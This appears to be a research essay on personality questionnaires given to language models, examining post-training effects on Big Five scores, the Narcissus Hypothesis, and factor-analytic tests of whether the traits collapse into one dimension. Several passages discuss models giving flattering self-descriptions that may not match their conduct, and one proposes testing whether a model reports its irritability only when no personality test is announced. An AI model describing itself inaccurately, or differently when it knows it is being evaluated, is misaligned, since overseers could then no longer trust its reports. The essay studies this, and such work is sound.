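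| Gemma 2B | 67 → 70 | 72 → 89 | 55 → 42 | 59 → 71 | 29 → 32 |

Conscientiousness rose in every pair and agreeableness in four out of five, but extraversion fell in every pair, openness fell in three and neuroticism rose in four. Post-training therefore moved these choices towards only part of the desirable profile. The result looks like a careful, obliging and rather reserved assistant.

The base models also scored on the desirable side of 50 for most traits. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 86 for conscientiousness and 18 for neuroticism before any tuning. These results support the pretraining explanation, at least for choices of this kind. They are weaker evidence about self-description, because a model can learn sensible advice from its training text without learning to describe itself flatteringly.

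Lee and colleagues also tested successive stages of one model. When Llama 2 7B was instruction-tuned into a version of Tulu 2, its agreeableness rose from 53 to 76 and its neuroticism fell from 34 to 20. Agreeableness was 75 and neuroticism 22 after preference training, which Lee and colleagues conclude has only a marginal effect.

Their own results for another model family don't fit this conclusion. Mistral 7B scored 18 for neuroticism, an instruction-tuned version scored 23, and Zephyr, which adds preference training, scored 40. Agreeableness was 74 in the first two and 67 in Zephyr. Preference training can evidently affect these scores, but here it moved both traits in the undesirable direction, the opposite of what the reward explanation predicts.

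The training data may explain the change. Lee and colleagues used a classifier to label training text as high or low on each trait. In Tulu 2's instruction-tuning data, the balance between high and low predicted the direction of the change for seven of eight traits (the Big Five and three "dark" traits). In UltraFeedback, its preference-training data, the preferred replies were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. GPT-4 rather than people ranked those replies, so this is little evidence about human raters. But the two findings together suggest that example answers can shape a model's apparent personality even when nobody rewards warmth.

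### Less human-like is not the same as more flattering

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict people's responses in psychological experiments, not the skew itself. It uses records of 208,021 participants and measures the probability that a model assigns to the response each person gave. Base models predicted these responses better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

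The experiments that Binz and colleagues added to an earlier collection involve tasks such as gambling, learning from rewards and judging words. None of them is a personality questionnaire, and questionnaire results appear only as background information about the participants. The study therefore shows that post-training makes models respond less like people across many tasks, but it does not show that their self-descriptions become more flattering.

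Further training does not always have this effect. It depends on what the developers train the model to do. After researchers trained Centaur on human choices, the model predicted people's choices better than before on tasks that were not in its training data, by 0.28 standard deviations.

### The Narcissus Hypothesis

Cadei and Internò propose that pretraining and feedback both contribute to the skew. People reward agreeable replies, those replies end up online, and developers train the next generation of models on them. Each generation should then give more agreeable replies than the last. They call this the Narcissus Hypothesis and test it on published personality scores for 31 models released from October 2019 to November 2024.

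They rescale each trait to run from 0 to 1 and combine the five into a social desirability score:

score = (*O* + *C* + *A* − *N* − *E* + 2) / 5

The letters are the initials of the five traits. Extraversion counts as undesirable here, whereas Salecha and colleagues count it as desirable. Reversing its sign would change individual models' scores, but would reduce the upward trend only from 0.0466 to about 0.042 a year.

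The trend is statistically strong (p = 0.000012), but it could have several causes other than a growing tendency to give socially desirable answers. Four of the five oldest models in the data (BART, GPT-3, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX) had no instruction tuning, while most of the later ones did. A model that answers at random scores 0.5, and the fitted line starts at 0.49. Part of the rise may therefore reflect models becoming able to answer questionnaires at all.

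The tests changed too. The oldest seven models all have scores from rating-scale questionnaires, whereas 15 of the later 24 have scores from TRAIT. Some entries are variants of the same model, so they aren't 31 independent observations. At least one date is wrong, because the table lists the chat version of Llama 2 six months before the base model Meta built it from. Cadei and Internò acknowledge that the tests and set-ups differ and that developers often don't disclose how they trained their models.

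If post-training caused the trend, the score should rise clearly when developers tune a base model. Applying the formula to the five TRAIT pairs above gives an average rise of 0.035, which is less than the trend's increase in one year. The score rises for Llama 2, OLMo and Gemma, but falls for Llama 3 and Mistral.

A direct test of the hypothesis would compare base models from successive years on the same questionnaire, because recycled text should affect them before any tuning. The scores from Lee and colleagues allow one such comparison within a model family. Agreeableness rose from 53 in the Llama 2 7B base model to 72 in the Llama 3 8B base model, and neuroticism fell from 34 to 22. This fits the hypothesis, but Meta also trained Llama 3 on far more text. In addition, OLMo 7B, a base model listed in the dataset as from April 2024, scored only 56 for agreeableness.

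### Is an agreeable model biased when it reports being agreeable?

Suppose a developer trains a model to be considerate, and the model then rates "Sympathize with others' feelings" as 5. By the standard of Leising and colleagues, this answer is biased only to the extent that the model's conduct doesn't justify it. If the model's replies are considerate, training has caused both the conduct and the high score, and the score is accurate. Evidence that post-training causes the skew therefore doesn't establish whether the skew is a bias.

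This defence doesn't cover every statement. The 50-item IPIP form includes "Leave my belongings around" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". A chatbot has no belongings and doesn't go to parties, so nothing it does could justify a flattering answer. The best answer may be to decline, but researchers rule that out when they require a digit. Many tuned models do decline when they can. Lee and colleagues found that eight tuned models refused about 54% of the statements on the Big Five Inventory when they could answer freely.

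Answers that depend on the format are also a problem for the defence. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 described itself as much calmer when it saw twenty statements at once than when it saw one. Its training was the same in both cases, so at most one of these descriptions can be an accurate report of its usual conduct.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues looked for a link between self-reports and behaviour in 12 tuned models. The tasks included moral dilemmas in which the model could give way to a user's opinion, and a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from human studies, close to the 50% expected by chance. They conclude that models' self-reports are largely disconnected from their behaviour.

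This is a good reason not to use the questionnaires to predict such behaviour, but it is weak evidence of flattery, because a card game doesn't test sympathy. The analysis also tests whether each model's behaviour varies with its self-reports, so a model that always claimed to be kind and always was kind would show no association.

Comparing models' self-descriptions with their choices in TRAIT is more informative, though the sets of models only partly overlap. After tuning, models described themselves as more open, but in most pairs they chose less open options in TRAIT, so the self-descriptions seem flattering. For conscientiousness, their choices became more conscientious while their self-descriptions showed no clear change, so the self-descriptions seem to understate the change.

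Researchers would need to measure conduct and self-description on the same scale to tell accurate reports from flattering ones. Observers could read a model's conversations without knowing which model wrote them, then rate the model on the same statements it used to rate itself. They should also rate people's conversations, because they may be too generous to any polite writer. Researchers would then have to compare the average levels of the self-ratings and observer ratings rather than correlate them across models. Repeating this at successive checkpoints would show whether self-descriptions improve before conduct does, which would point to flattery.

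Another test is to train a model to behave badly and see whether it reports doing so. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) comes close to this. It trained models on text expressing high or low levels of each trait, and their questionnaire scores moved in the trained direction, even when that direction was unflattering. This counts against a fixed habit of self-flattery, although the models may have learned only to answer in character. A stronger test would be to train a model to be irritable, confirm this in its conversations, and then ask about its temper with and without announcing a personality test. If the model reported its irritability only when no test was announced, the favourable answers it gave on the announced test would be hard to defend as accurate.

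## What would show that five traits are really one good-versus-bad dimension?

The Big Five are independent in theory, but people's scores on them correlate. Once neuroticism is reverse-scored as emotional stability, most of the correlations are positive, so people who call themselves kind also tend to call themselves organised and calm. Some psychologists think one general trait underlies all five. Others think the scores correlate because some people rate themselves more favourably than others do. Both explanations could also apply to language models, and the debate about humans shows what evidence could decide between them.

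### The dispute about people

Digman (1997), in *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five*, analysed trait correlations from 14 studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults, and found two broader factors in all of them. Alpha combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, while beta combined extraversion and intellect, which is close to openness. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality*, a reanalysis of the same 14 sets of correlations, casts doubt on this result. For almost every set, the two-factor model fitted badly, gave improper solutions (such as negative variances), or both.

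Janek Musek proposed a single factor above Digman's two, which he called the general factor of personality, or the Big One. In *A general factor of personality* (2007), he found a very strong first factor in three samples that had taken different questionnaires. People who scored high on it scored in the desirable direction on all five traits. *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) pooled the correlations from 212 samples with 144,117 people. It found support for alpha and beta with a general factor above them, and the general factor was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance.

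The rival view is that the general factor mostly reflects the rater rather than the person rated. Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, compared different raters' descriptions of the same people. If some people really are better all round, raters who know them should agree on who they are. But the general evaluative factor, which the researchers called halo, was mainly unique to each rater. Raters agreed moderately on Digman's two factors, alpha and beta, so these may be partly real. Schimmack (2019), in *When personality psychologists are high*, described the published model, which contains both halo and Digman's factors, as a compromise after a dispute with a reviewer.

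Rewording the questionnaire is another way to test for evaluative bias. In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009) attributed almost all the variance the traits shared on three questionnaires to one factor related to social desirability. When they made the statements more neutral, people high in social desirability changed their answers considerably more than people low in it, who answered much as before.

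Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, had psychology students reword personality statements to be more neutral. "Love to help others", for instance, could become "Have a need to help others". In a sample of 127 people, the average correlation between traits fell from 0.27 with the original statements to 0.09 with the neutral ones. The neutral scales were also less reliable, which lowers correlations. Based on the published reliabilities, though, this alone should have reduced the average only to about 0.23, so most of the drop needs another explanation.

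Supporters of a real general trait reply that it predicts what people do. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which the factor predicted arrests, popularity with classmates and the number of new customers that sales staff attracted. Giving flattering answers to a questionnaire seems unlikely to keep someone from being arrested. Supporters also argue that neutral wording may change what a statement measures, since needing to help others isn't quite the same as loving to help them. If the general trait is social effectiveness, removing social effectiveness from the statements will shrink the factor.

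*Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized*, a 2014 study by Bäckström, Björklund and Larsson, partly answers this objection. The study found that neutrally worded statements predicted behaviour about as well as the originals, while the traits correlated less with one another. However, people rated their own behaviour, so the same bias could affect both the trait scores and the behaviour ratings.

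The same problem affects the main result of van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues. Across 142 data sources with 36,268 people, the general factor correlated 0.85 with self-reported trait emotional intelligence, but only 0.28 with emotional intelligence measured as an ability. A habit of rating oneself generously would inflate the first correlation much more than the second.

Bias alone doesn't explain Bäckström's own findings either. In *Social desirability in personality inventories: The nature of the evaluative factor* (2014), Bäckström and Björklund found that the factor in people's self-ratings did not correlate with the one in their peers' ratings. But in his project report, *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness of Personality Inventories*, Bäckström says that people who evaluated themselves positively also got better job ratings from their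 superiors, even after controlling for the Big Five. Managers may rate confident people more highly. The factor seems to contain both bias and something related to job ratings, and neither would make the five traits redundant.

### What a single factor predicts

Factor analysis explains correlations between scores by assuming that the scores share one or more unobserved causes. With one cause, the model is

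*T*ₖ = *λ*ₖ*g* + *u*ₖ

where *T*ₖ is a respondent's score on trait *k*, *g* is the general factor, *λ*ₖ (the loading) is how strongly the trait depends on that factor, and *u*ₖ is everything else in the score, including noise. We reverse neuroticism so that a high score is desirable on every trait. If we also scale *g* and every *T*ₖ to have a variance of 1, and the leftover parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two traits is the product of their loadings. Two traits with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.4.

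The one-dimension hypothesis is demanding because five loadings, one per trait, have to account for all ten correlations between the traits. Any four traits can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the hypothesis is right, multiplying the two correlations in each split should give the same product all three times.

The original questionnaire in the study by Bäckström and Björklund fails this check. For extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, the three products are 0.165, 0.032 and 0.005. Extraversion and openness correlate at 0.59, while openness and conscientiousness correlate at only 0.02. The sample is small, but that gap is too large to be due to chance. Traits can therefore correlate positively on average even when one factor can't explain the pattern of their correlations.

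Many studies report a principal component instead of a factor. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. Suppose all five traits correlate at the same positive value *r*. By symmetry, they get equal weights. The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 + 20*r*, because there are five variances of 1 and ten pairs of traits, each of which counts twice. Principal components use weights whose squares add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√5 and the variance becomes 1 + 4*r*. The total variance of the five scores is 5, so the first component takes a share of

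(1 + 4*r*) / 5

The general factor itself explains only *r* of the variance, since each loading is √*r*.

| Correlation between traits | First component | General factor | Left in each trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Five unrelated traits would already give a first component with 20% of the variance, so one with 36% may be a less substantial general factor than it sounds. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues acknowledge that principal components overestimate the general factor because they include variance that the traits don't share. They say the factor usually accounts for 20% to 60% of the variance.

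The baseline also depends on the number of scores. Bäckström and Björklund report that neutral wording reduced the first component's share from 27.8% to 19.8%. But they analysed 20 small groups of statements, for which the baseline is 5%, so those figures can't be used in the formula for five traits.

### How flattery can create a factor

A flattering bonus that is the same for every respondent changes no correlation, so a desirability skew alone is not evidence of a general factor. Now suppose the bonus varies, so that some respondents add a lot to all five traits, others add little, and a few mark themselves down. Let the traits and the bonus each have a variance of 1, with the traits correlated at 0.2 with each other and unrelated to the bonus. Each score then has a variance of 2. Because all five scores share the bonus, the covariance between any two rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and their correlation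 becomes 1.2/2 = 0.6. The first component's share of the total variance rises from 36% to 68%.

In this example the average bonus could be zero. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 people, found almost no difference between people's average self-ratings and the average ratings others gave them (−0.038 standard deviations). That is evidence against general self-enhancement in people, unless the other raters were just as generous. It isn't evidence against halo, because generous and harsh self-raters can cancel out in the average while still raising the correlations between traits.

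The bonus leaves the differences between the traits unchanged. Someone who was two points more conscientious than outgoing still is, because both scores received the same bonus. The trait-specific part of each score still has a variance of 0.8, but this is now 40% of the total variance instead of 80%.

A real collapse could produce the same correlation if the general part of each trait kept its original variance of 0.2 while the specific part shrank from 0.8 to 0.13. The correlation would again be about 0.6, but respondents would hardly differ in anything specific to one trait. The variance of each score would fall from 1 to 0.33, whereas the bonus raised it to 2. Correlations alone don't show this difference, so researchers should report the variances as well.

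### Ceilings and yea-saying

Scores near the end of a scale can hide a common factor, so more flattering answers can produce less evidence of one. For example, on an unlimited scale, four respondents might score 4, 5, 6 and 7 for agreeableness and 2, 3, 4 and 5 for extraversion, which is a perfect correlation. If the scale stops at 5, the agreeableness scores become 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the correlation falls to 0.77. If all four then add another point to agreeableness to look better, they all score 5, and the correlation can't be computed because the agreeableness scores no longer vary.

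The effect can be large even when some variation remains. Suppose two normally distributed traits correlate at 0.6, but nine in ten respondents get the top score on each trait and the rest score one step below it. The observed correlation would be only about 0.32. If this happened to all five traits, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 68% to about 46%.

Some models' average scores are already close to the scale's upper limit, such as GPT-5's 4.69 for conscientiousness. A weak correlation between traits may then mean that the traits are separate, or that the scores had little room to vary. Researchers can check whether the scale is limiting scores by counting how many answers are at either end, and by adding statements that fewer respondents fully endorse.

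Yea-saying is a different problem that can look like a general factor in the raw answers. Meyer and colleagues compared raw answers within each trait, and the same comparison across traits can also distinguish yea-saying from a general factor.

The relevant property of a statement is whether it is flattering, not how it is keyed. "Get upset easily" is forward-keyed for neuroticism, but agreeing with it is unflattering. It should correlate negatively with "Sympathize with others' feelings" if respondents differ mainly in how good they want to look, and positively if they differ mainly in how readily they agree.

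The evaluative factor and acquiescence can both operate at once. Let *e* be how strongly the evaluative factor affects each standardised answer, and *a* how strongly acquiescence does. If the two are independent and the statements have nothing else in common, two flattering statements correlate at *a*² + *e*², while a flattering and an unflattering one correlate at *a*² − *e*². Half the difference between these correlations is *e*², the evaluative part, and half their sum is *a*², the part due to acquiescence. For example, correlations of 0.5 and −0.1 give *e*² = 0.3 and *a*² = 0.2.

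Trait scores alone don't allow this separation, and an unbalanced key can distort them in either direction. On the 50-item IPIP form, yea-saying makes a respondent look kinder but less calm. This lowers the correlation between those two traits and could hide an evaluative factor.

### The tests for a collapse

A claim that the five traits have collapsed into one requires a dominant general factor, not just positive correlations. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), a chapter of Musek's book on the general factor, covers 21 sets of Big Five correlations from people. Musek measured the factor's strength with hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variance in a total score comes from the general factor. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* gives a rule of thumb that hierarchical omega should be at least 0.50 and preferably 0.75.

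When Musek allowed for three narrower factors below the general one, omega reached 0.50 in 18 of the 21 datasets but 0.75 in only one. With two narrower factors, it reached 0.50 in only five datasets, and for a dataset from 50 IPIP items it fell from 0.40 to 0.07. Five trait scores are too few to determine how many narrower factors there are, so researchers should analyse the individual statements and show that the result doesn't depend on the number chosen.

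Studies should also report how well a single factor fits, because even the largest factor in the data can leave out much of how the traits relate. For Digman's pooled data, Musek's simplest one-factor model had an error (RMSEA) of 0.188, and values above 0.10 usually count as poor. Adding two parameters lowered the error to 0.056.

The loadings must also follow desirability, with flattering statements loading strongly in one direction, unflattering ones in the other, and neutral ones hardly at all. Five positive trait loadings are weak evidence of this, because any general factor behind positive correlations would produce them. Researchers need desirability ratings for many statements, and these are easy to get. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) cite early work in which raters agreed well on how desirable various personal descriptions were. Bäckström and Björklund used each statement's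 average rating, after reversal, as a stand-in for desirability. These averages correlated at 0.42 to 0.62 with the statements' loadings on the first component across three questionnaires. For models, separate desirability ratings would be better, because a high average may only mean that the statement is true of them.

Pairs of words can make this test more precise. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe similar behaviour, but the first is praise and the second is criticism. The same is true of "generous" and "extravagant". Respondents who call themselves thrifty should also call themselves generous if they answer mainly by value, but should be more willing to call themselves stingy if they answer by content. Bäckström and Björklund point out that such pairs are hard to find for many traits.

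If the five traits are really one good-versus-bad dimension, little trait-specific variance should remain after accounting for it. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) recast the three largest factors in people's trait ratings so that one was general evaluation, but the other two were still descriptive. Finding a good-versus-bad dimension therefore doesn't rule out others.

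Some of the variance that the traits don't share is measurement noise, and the rest is specific to each trait. If the traits all correlate at 0.6, a single common factor leaves 40% of each trait's variance unexplained. With a reliability of 0.85, 15 points of this are noise and 25 are specific to the trait. Dividing the correlation by the reliability gives 0.71, the correlation we would expect without noise. If the traits were really one dimension, this figure would be close to 1. Researchers can estimate the noise in models' answers by giving each respondent the same questionnaire repeatedly, provided that they use the same unit of analysis for the reliability and the correlations.

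Finally, the result must hold across instruments. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues report that general factors from different questionnaires given to people correlate at about 0.60 on average, compared with 0.40 to 0.80 for extraversion scales. That agreement is respectable, but a stable habit of flattering oneself would also produce agreement between self-rating questionnaires. At least one instrument should therefore use something other than self-ratings, such as choices in everyday situations or observers' ratings of conversations.

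Using two instruments also allows a direct test of whether the traits remain distinct. In the rewording experiment, people's scores on the original and neutral versions of the same trait correlated at 0.60 to 0.84, far above the average of 0.27 between different traits on the original version, so the traits had plainly not collapsed into one dimension in those people. If the traits did collapse, a respondent's conscientiousness score on one instrument would predict agreeableness on the other about as well as it predicted conscientiousness on the other, allowing for differences in reliability, and we would learn almost nothing by measuring the two traits separately.

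## Do the Big Five collapse into one dimension in models' answers?

To see how traits correlate, researchers need respondents whose answers differ, but answers rarely vary across repeated runs of one model. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a Big Five questionnaire at three temperatures without assigning them a character, and the models answered most statements the same way every time. Researchers have therefore either asked one model to play many characters or compared many models.

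### One model playing many characters

Sühr and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), which has 60 statements, 12 for each trait. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to answer as 100 different characters, each described in a few sentences, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. In one version the model rated each statement in a fresh context, and in another its earlier answers stayed in the context.

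In people's answers to this questionnaire, the statements fall into five blocks, one per trait, and the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements in each block point in opposite directions. None of the models produced these blocks. When each statement had its own context, only GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed statements, and only to a limited extent.

The poor separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements looks more like yea-saying or noise than a good-versus-bad factor. On most traits, one of the two sets of statements is the flattering one, so characters who differed mainly in how good they sounded would have separated the sets very clearly.

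Sühr and colleagues found other signs of yea-saying when they gave the 50-item IPIP form to the models without characters and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. They calculated trait scores separately from the forward and reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the reverse-keyed average from the forward one. Someone who answers 5 throughout gets a difference of 4, and people average about 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, so these models tended to agree both that they were outgoing and that they were quiet. GPT-4's result is less clear, because 11% of people show at least as large a difference. The form's unbalanced key could also explain part of the difference, since a model whose answers indicate less calm than kindness gets a positive difference even without yea-saying.

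Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, tested later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the older 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). They used 150 characters like those above, plus 1,000 based on real participants in a BBC survey. The participants' descriptions gave mostly demographic details, such as age, sex, education, occupation and income.

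Both teams ran confirmatory factor analyses, in which the researcher specifies in advance which trait each statement measures and checks how well that model reproduces the correlations among the statements. The table shows the results for five factors. Relative fit compares the model with one in which all the statements are unrelated. A perfect model has a relative fit of 1 and an error (RMSEA) of 0. Sühr and colleagues treat a relative fit of at least 0.95 and an error of at most 0.06 as acceptable. The BFI rows come from Petrov and colleagues. The other rows come from Sühr and colleagues and cover only statements in separate contexts.

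| Respondents | Questionnaire | Relative fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50-item IPIP | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, 100 characters | BFI-2 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 characters | BFI-2 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, 100 characters | BFI-2 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| People | BFI | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, 150 characters | BFI | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, 150 characters | BFI | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, 1,000 demographic characters | BFI | 0.57 | 0.06 |
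| GPT-4, 1,000 demographic characters | BFI | estimation failed | estimation failed |

Relative fit is worse for the language models' answers than for people's in every case, but it is also well below 0.95 for people. Five-factor models of questionnaire items are evidently too simple even for human answers. Fit tends to look worse when the sample is small and the questionnaire is long, so some of the gap may come from having only 100 or 150 characters.

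A low error can also be misleading. With the demographic characters, GPT-3.5 had the same error as people, 0.06, but most of its statements loaded weakly on their traits. If statements hardly correlate, a factor model can have a low error because there is little correlation to explain. High reliability can mislead too. Llama 2's trait scales had an average reliability (Cronbach's α) of 0.85, which many researchers would accept without further checks, but the five-factor model fitted its answers very badly.

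Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 lacks measurement invariance between people and models. They could not run the formal test, which compares the loadings in the two groups, because it requires the factor model to fit each group first. Their conclusion rests instead on the missing blocks and the poor fit. This evidence is strong enough to argue against interpreting the models' scores like people's, because statements can hardly have the same relation to the traits in both groups if one group's answers don't show the traits.

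### A bad fit for five factors is not a good fit for one

This poor fit alone can't show that the five traits have merged, because a one-factor model is a restricted version of a five-factor model. In the five-factor model, each statement depends on one trait, and the ten correlations between the traits can take any value. If we fix all ten at 1 or −1, the traits become a single dimension.

For a 60-item questionnaire, a one-factor model estimates 120 quantities, and a model with five correlated factors estimates ten more. The one-factor model is a restricted version of the five-factor model, so it can't reproduce the same data more closely. Some fit indices adjust for the number of quantities estimated, but a difference of ten barely matters when there are 1,830 variances and covariances to reproduce. So if five correlated factors reach a relative fit of only 0.53 for GPT-4, one factor would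 do no better. This assumes that Sühr and colleagues let the factors correlate, which is the default in their software.

They tested a "single component" model, but it has one factor for each trait and they tested each trait separately, so the results don't show whether one factor covers all five.

Most of the misfit must come from something other than the traits merging. Yea-saying and small clusters of similarly worded statements are possible causes. When researchers add a factor for yea-saying and three narrower factors within each trait, the fit to people's answers becomes acceptable or nearly so. Sühr and colleagues also tried this with the language models' answers, but the estimation never reached a solution.

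Correlations close to 1 between the factors would be better evidence that they merge. Petrov and colleagues come nearest to finding this. With the 150 characters, correlations between traits were substantially higher in both models than in people. With the demographic characters, they were still higher than in people, but the results were less clear. GPT-4's factor model failed for the demographic characters because the estimates implied a negative variance, which is impossible. This can happen when traits overlap almost completely. For example, if the estimated correlation between two standardised traits is 1.05, the difference between them has a variance of −0.1. Petrov and colleagues think high covariances between the factors were the likely cause.

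However, a strong good-versus-bad factor should also have made each scale reliable, because all its statements, once reversed where necessary, would reflect the same impression of the character. With the demographic characters, only four of GPT-4's 13 scales, which include measures of mood, aggression and creativity, reached a reliability of 0.70. The statements within a scale therefore don't have much in common, although the traits may overlap a great deal in whatever their statements do share.

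Neither team fitted a single factor to all the statements. Comparing that model with one that keeps the traits separate would show how much merging them worsens the fit. If the fit hardly changed and both models fitted well, that would be good evidence for one dimension. If both fitted badly, as seems possible for GPT-4's demographic characters, a similar fit would show only that neither model describes the answers.

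### Two questionnaires for the same characters

The most favourable evidence for separate traits comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a preprint by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers had 18 models each answer the BFI and the 300-item IPIP-NEO while playing the same characters.

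This allows a direct test for collapse, by comparing how well a trait on one questionnaire predicts the same trait and the other traits on the second. The table shows the preprint's average correlations for eight instruction-tuned models, ignoring the sign of correlations between different traits. The last column divides the different-trait figure by the same-trait figure, so it would be about 1 after a complete collapse.

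| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

No model's answers collapsed completely into one dimension, and the best models were far from it. GPT-4o can evidently score a character's conscientiousness without just copying the agreeableness score. Within each family, the smaller models came closer to one dimension, so part of the overlap between traits may reflect a limited ability to distinguish them.

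The overlap is still larger than the average of 0.27 that Bäckström and Björklund found among people, though they used different questionnaires. The different-trait averages ignore signs, so they don't show whether the overlap follows desirability.

Serapio-García and colleagues also ran an exploratory factor analysis on the IPIP-NEO. More than 72% of the statements loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral. But they fixed the number of factors at five beforehand, so the analysis could not have produced a one-factor solution. Even for the best models, the factors captured some traits poorly. GPT-4o's extraversion factor correlated at only 0.41 with its extraversion score, compared with 0.90 for openness.

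### How characters can build in the correlations

All these results depend on the characters. The three teams took their short character sketches from PersonaChat, a collection of self-descriptions written for dialogue research. One sketch in the preprint describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father, has a mother who works at a bank, and works in an animal shelter. The sketch contains a hint about kindness but very little about tidiness or temper, so the model has to fill in the rest.

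If the model fills the gaps with a general impression of how nice the character seems, the traits will correlate. Anusic and colleagues found that this kind of halo in human ratings was mostly specific to the rater. Here one model rates every character, so its halo affects all of them.

The correlations between traits also depend on the mix of characters. Suppose the model adds half a point to every desirable trait when a sketch contains an appealing detail and subtracts half a point when it contains an unappealing one. Suppose also that the rest of the variation in each trait has a standard deviation of half a point and is unrelated across traits. If half the sketches contain each kind of detail, the traits will correlate at 0.5. If only one in ten contains the unappealing detail and the rest contain the appealing one, the correlation falls to 0.26, even though the model treats each detail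 the same way.

In another experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues described 32 characters, one for each combination of extremely high and extremely low levels of the five traits. The levels are uncorrelated across this set, so a model that followed the descriptions perfectly would produce uncorrelated trait scores, regardless of which traits it associates with niceness.

The preprint also has far fewer independent characters than questionnaires. Its correlations come from 1,250 completed questionnaires per model, but these combine only 50 sketches with 25 variations in the wording of the instructions and answer options. A correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.46 with 1,250 independent respondents, but 0.16 to 0.63 with 50. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that this duplication makes the data unsuitable for ordinary factor analysis.

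Each demographic character matches a real participant, so its combination of details is not invented. But age, income and education are only weakly related to personality, so they again give the model little information about it. In Petrov and colleagues' data, both models' answers clustered on the desirable side of the scale, mostly at 2 and 4. Their trait scores differed from the real participants' by about 0.6 points on average, and the errors were largest for disagreeable, disorganised, introverted and anxious people. Petrov and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training for friendliness is partly responsible. A model that gives everyone much the same favourable profile will produce this pattern of errors whatever the cause, even if its trait scores are not strongly correlated.

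### Fifty models and forty-five questionnaires

Comparing models avoids the problem of invented characters. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, thinking styles, values, mental health and well-being. Each prompt contained one statement, and the prompts in the main analysis didn't specify who was answering.

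They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the statements by their loadings on the questionnaire's leading dimension. They then standardised the 45 scores and ran a principal component analysis on them. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than 0.50 in absolute value.

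The first component is clearly dominant, accounting for 47.1% of the variance. If all 45 scores correlated equally with each other, after reversing some where necessary, that share would imply a correlation of about 0.46. If the questionnaires were unrelated and many models were tested, the share would be only about 2%.

The questionnaires share more than the first component, though. If they shared nothing else, the second component would explain roughly 5% of the variance in a sample of 50 models, by a rough calculation, but it explains 12.0%. Noise probably doesn't account for most of the remaining variance, because models' average answers to 35 statements that appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale correlated at 0.915 between the two. If the Big Five collapsed completely into one dimension, the first component would leave much less variance unexplained than the 53% in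 these data.

The 47.1% is also a share of the variance in the 45 scores, not in all the answers. Reducing a questionnaire to its leading dimension discards everything else in it. If the leading dimension of every questionnaire were a habit of agreeing, the first component's share could approach 100% even if each questionnaire also measured several separate traits, because the researchers would have dropped those traits before the final analysis. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the additional dimensions for simplicity.

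The loss can be large. If a questionnaire's leading dimension accounts for 30% of the variance in its answers, and the shared component accounts for 47% of that dimension's variance, their overlap accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the answers.

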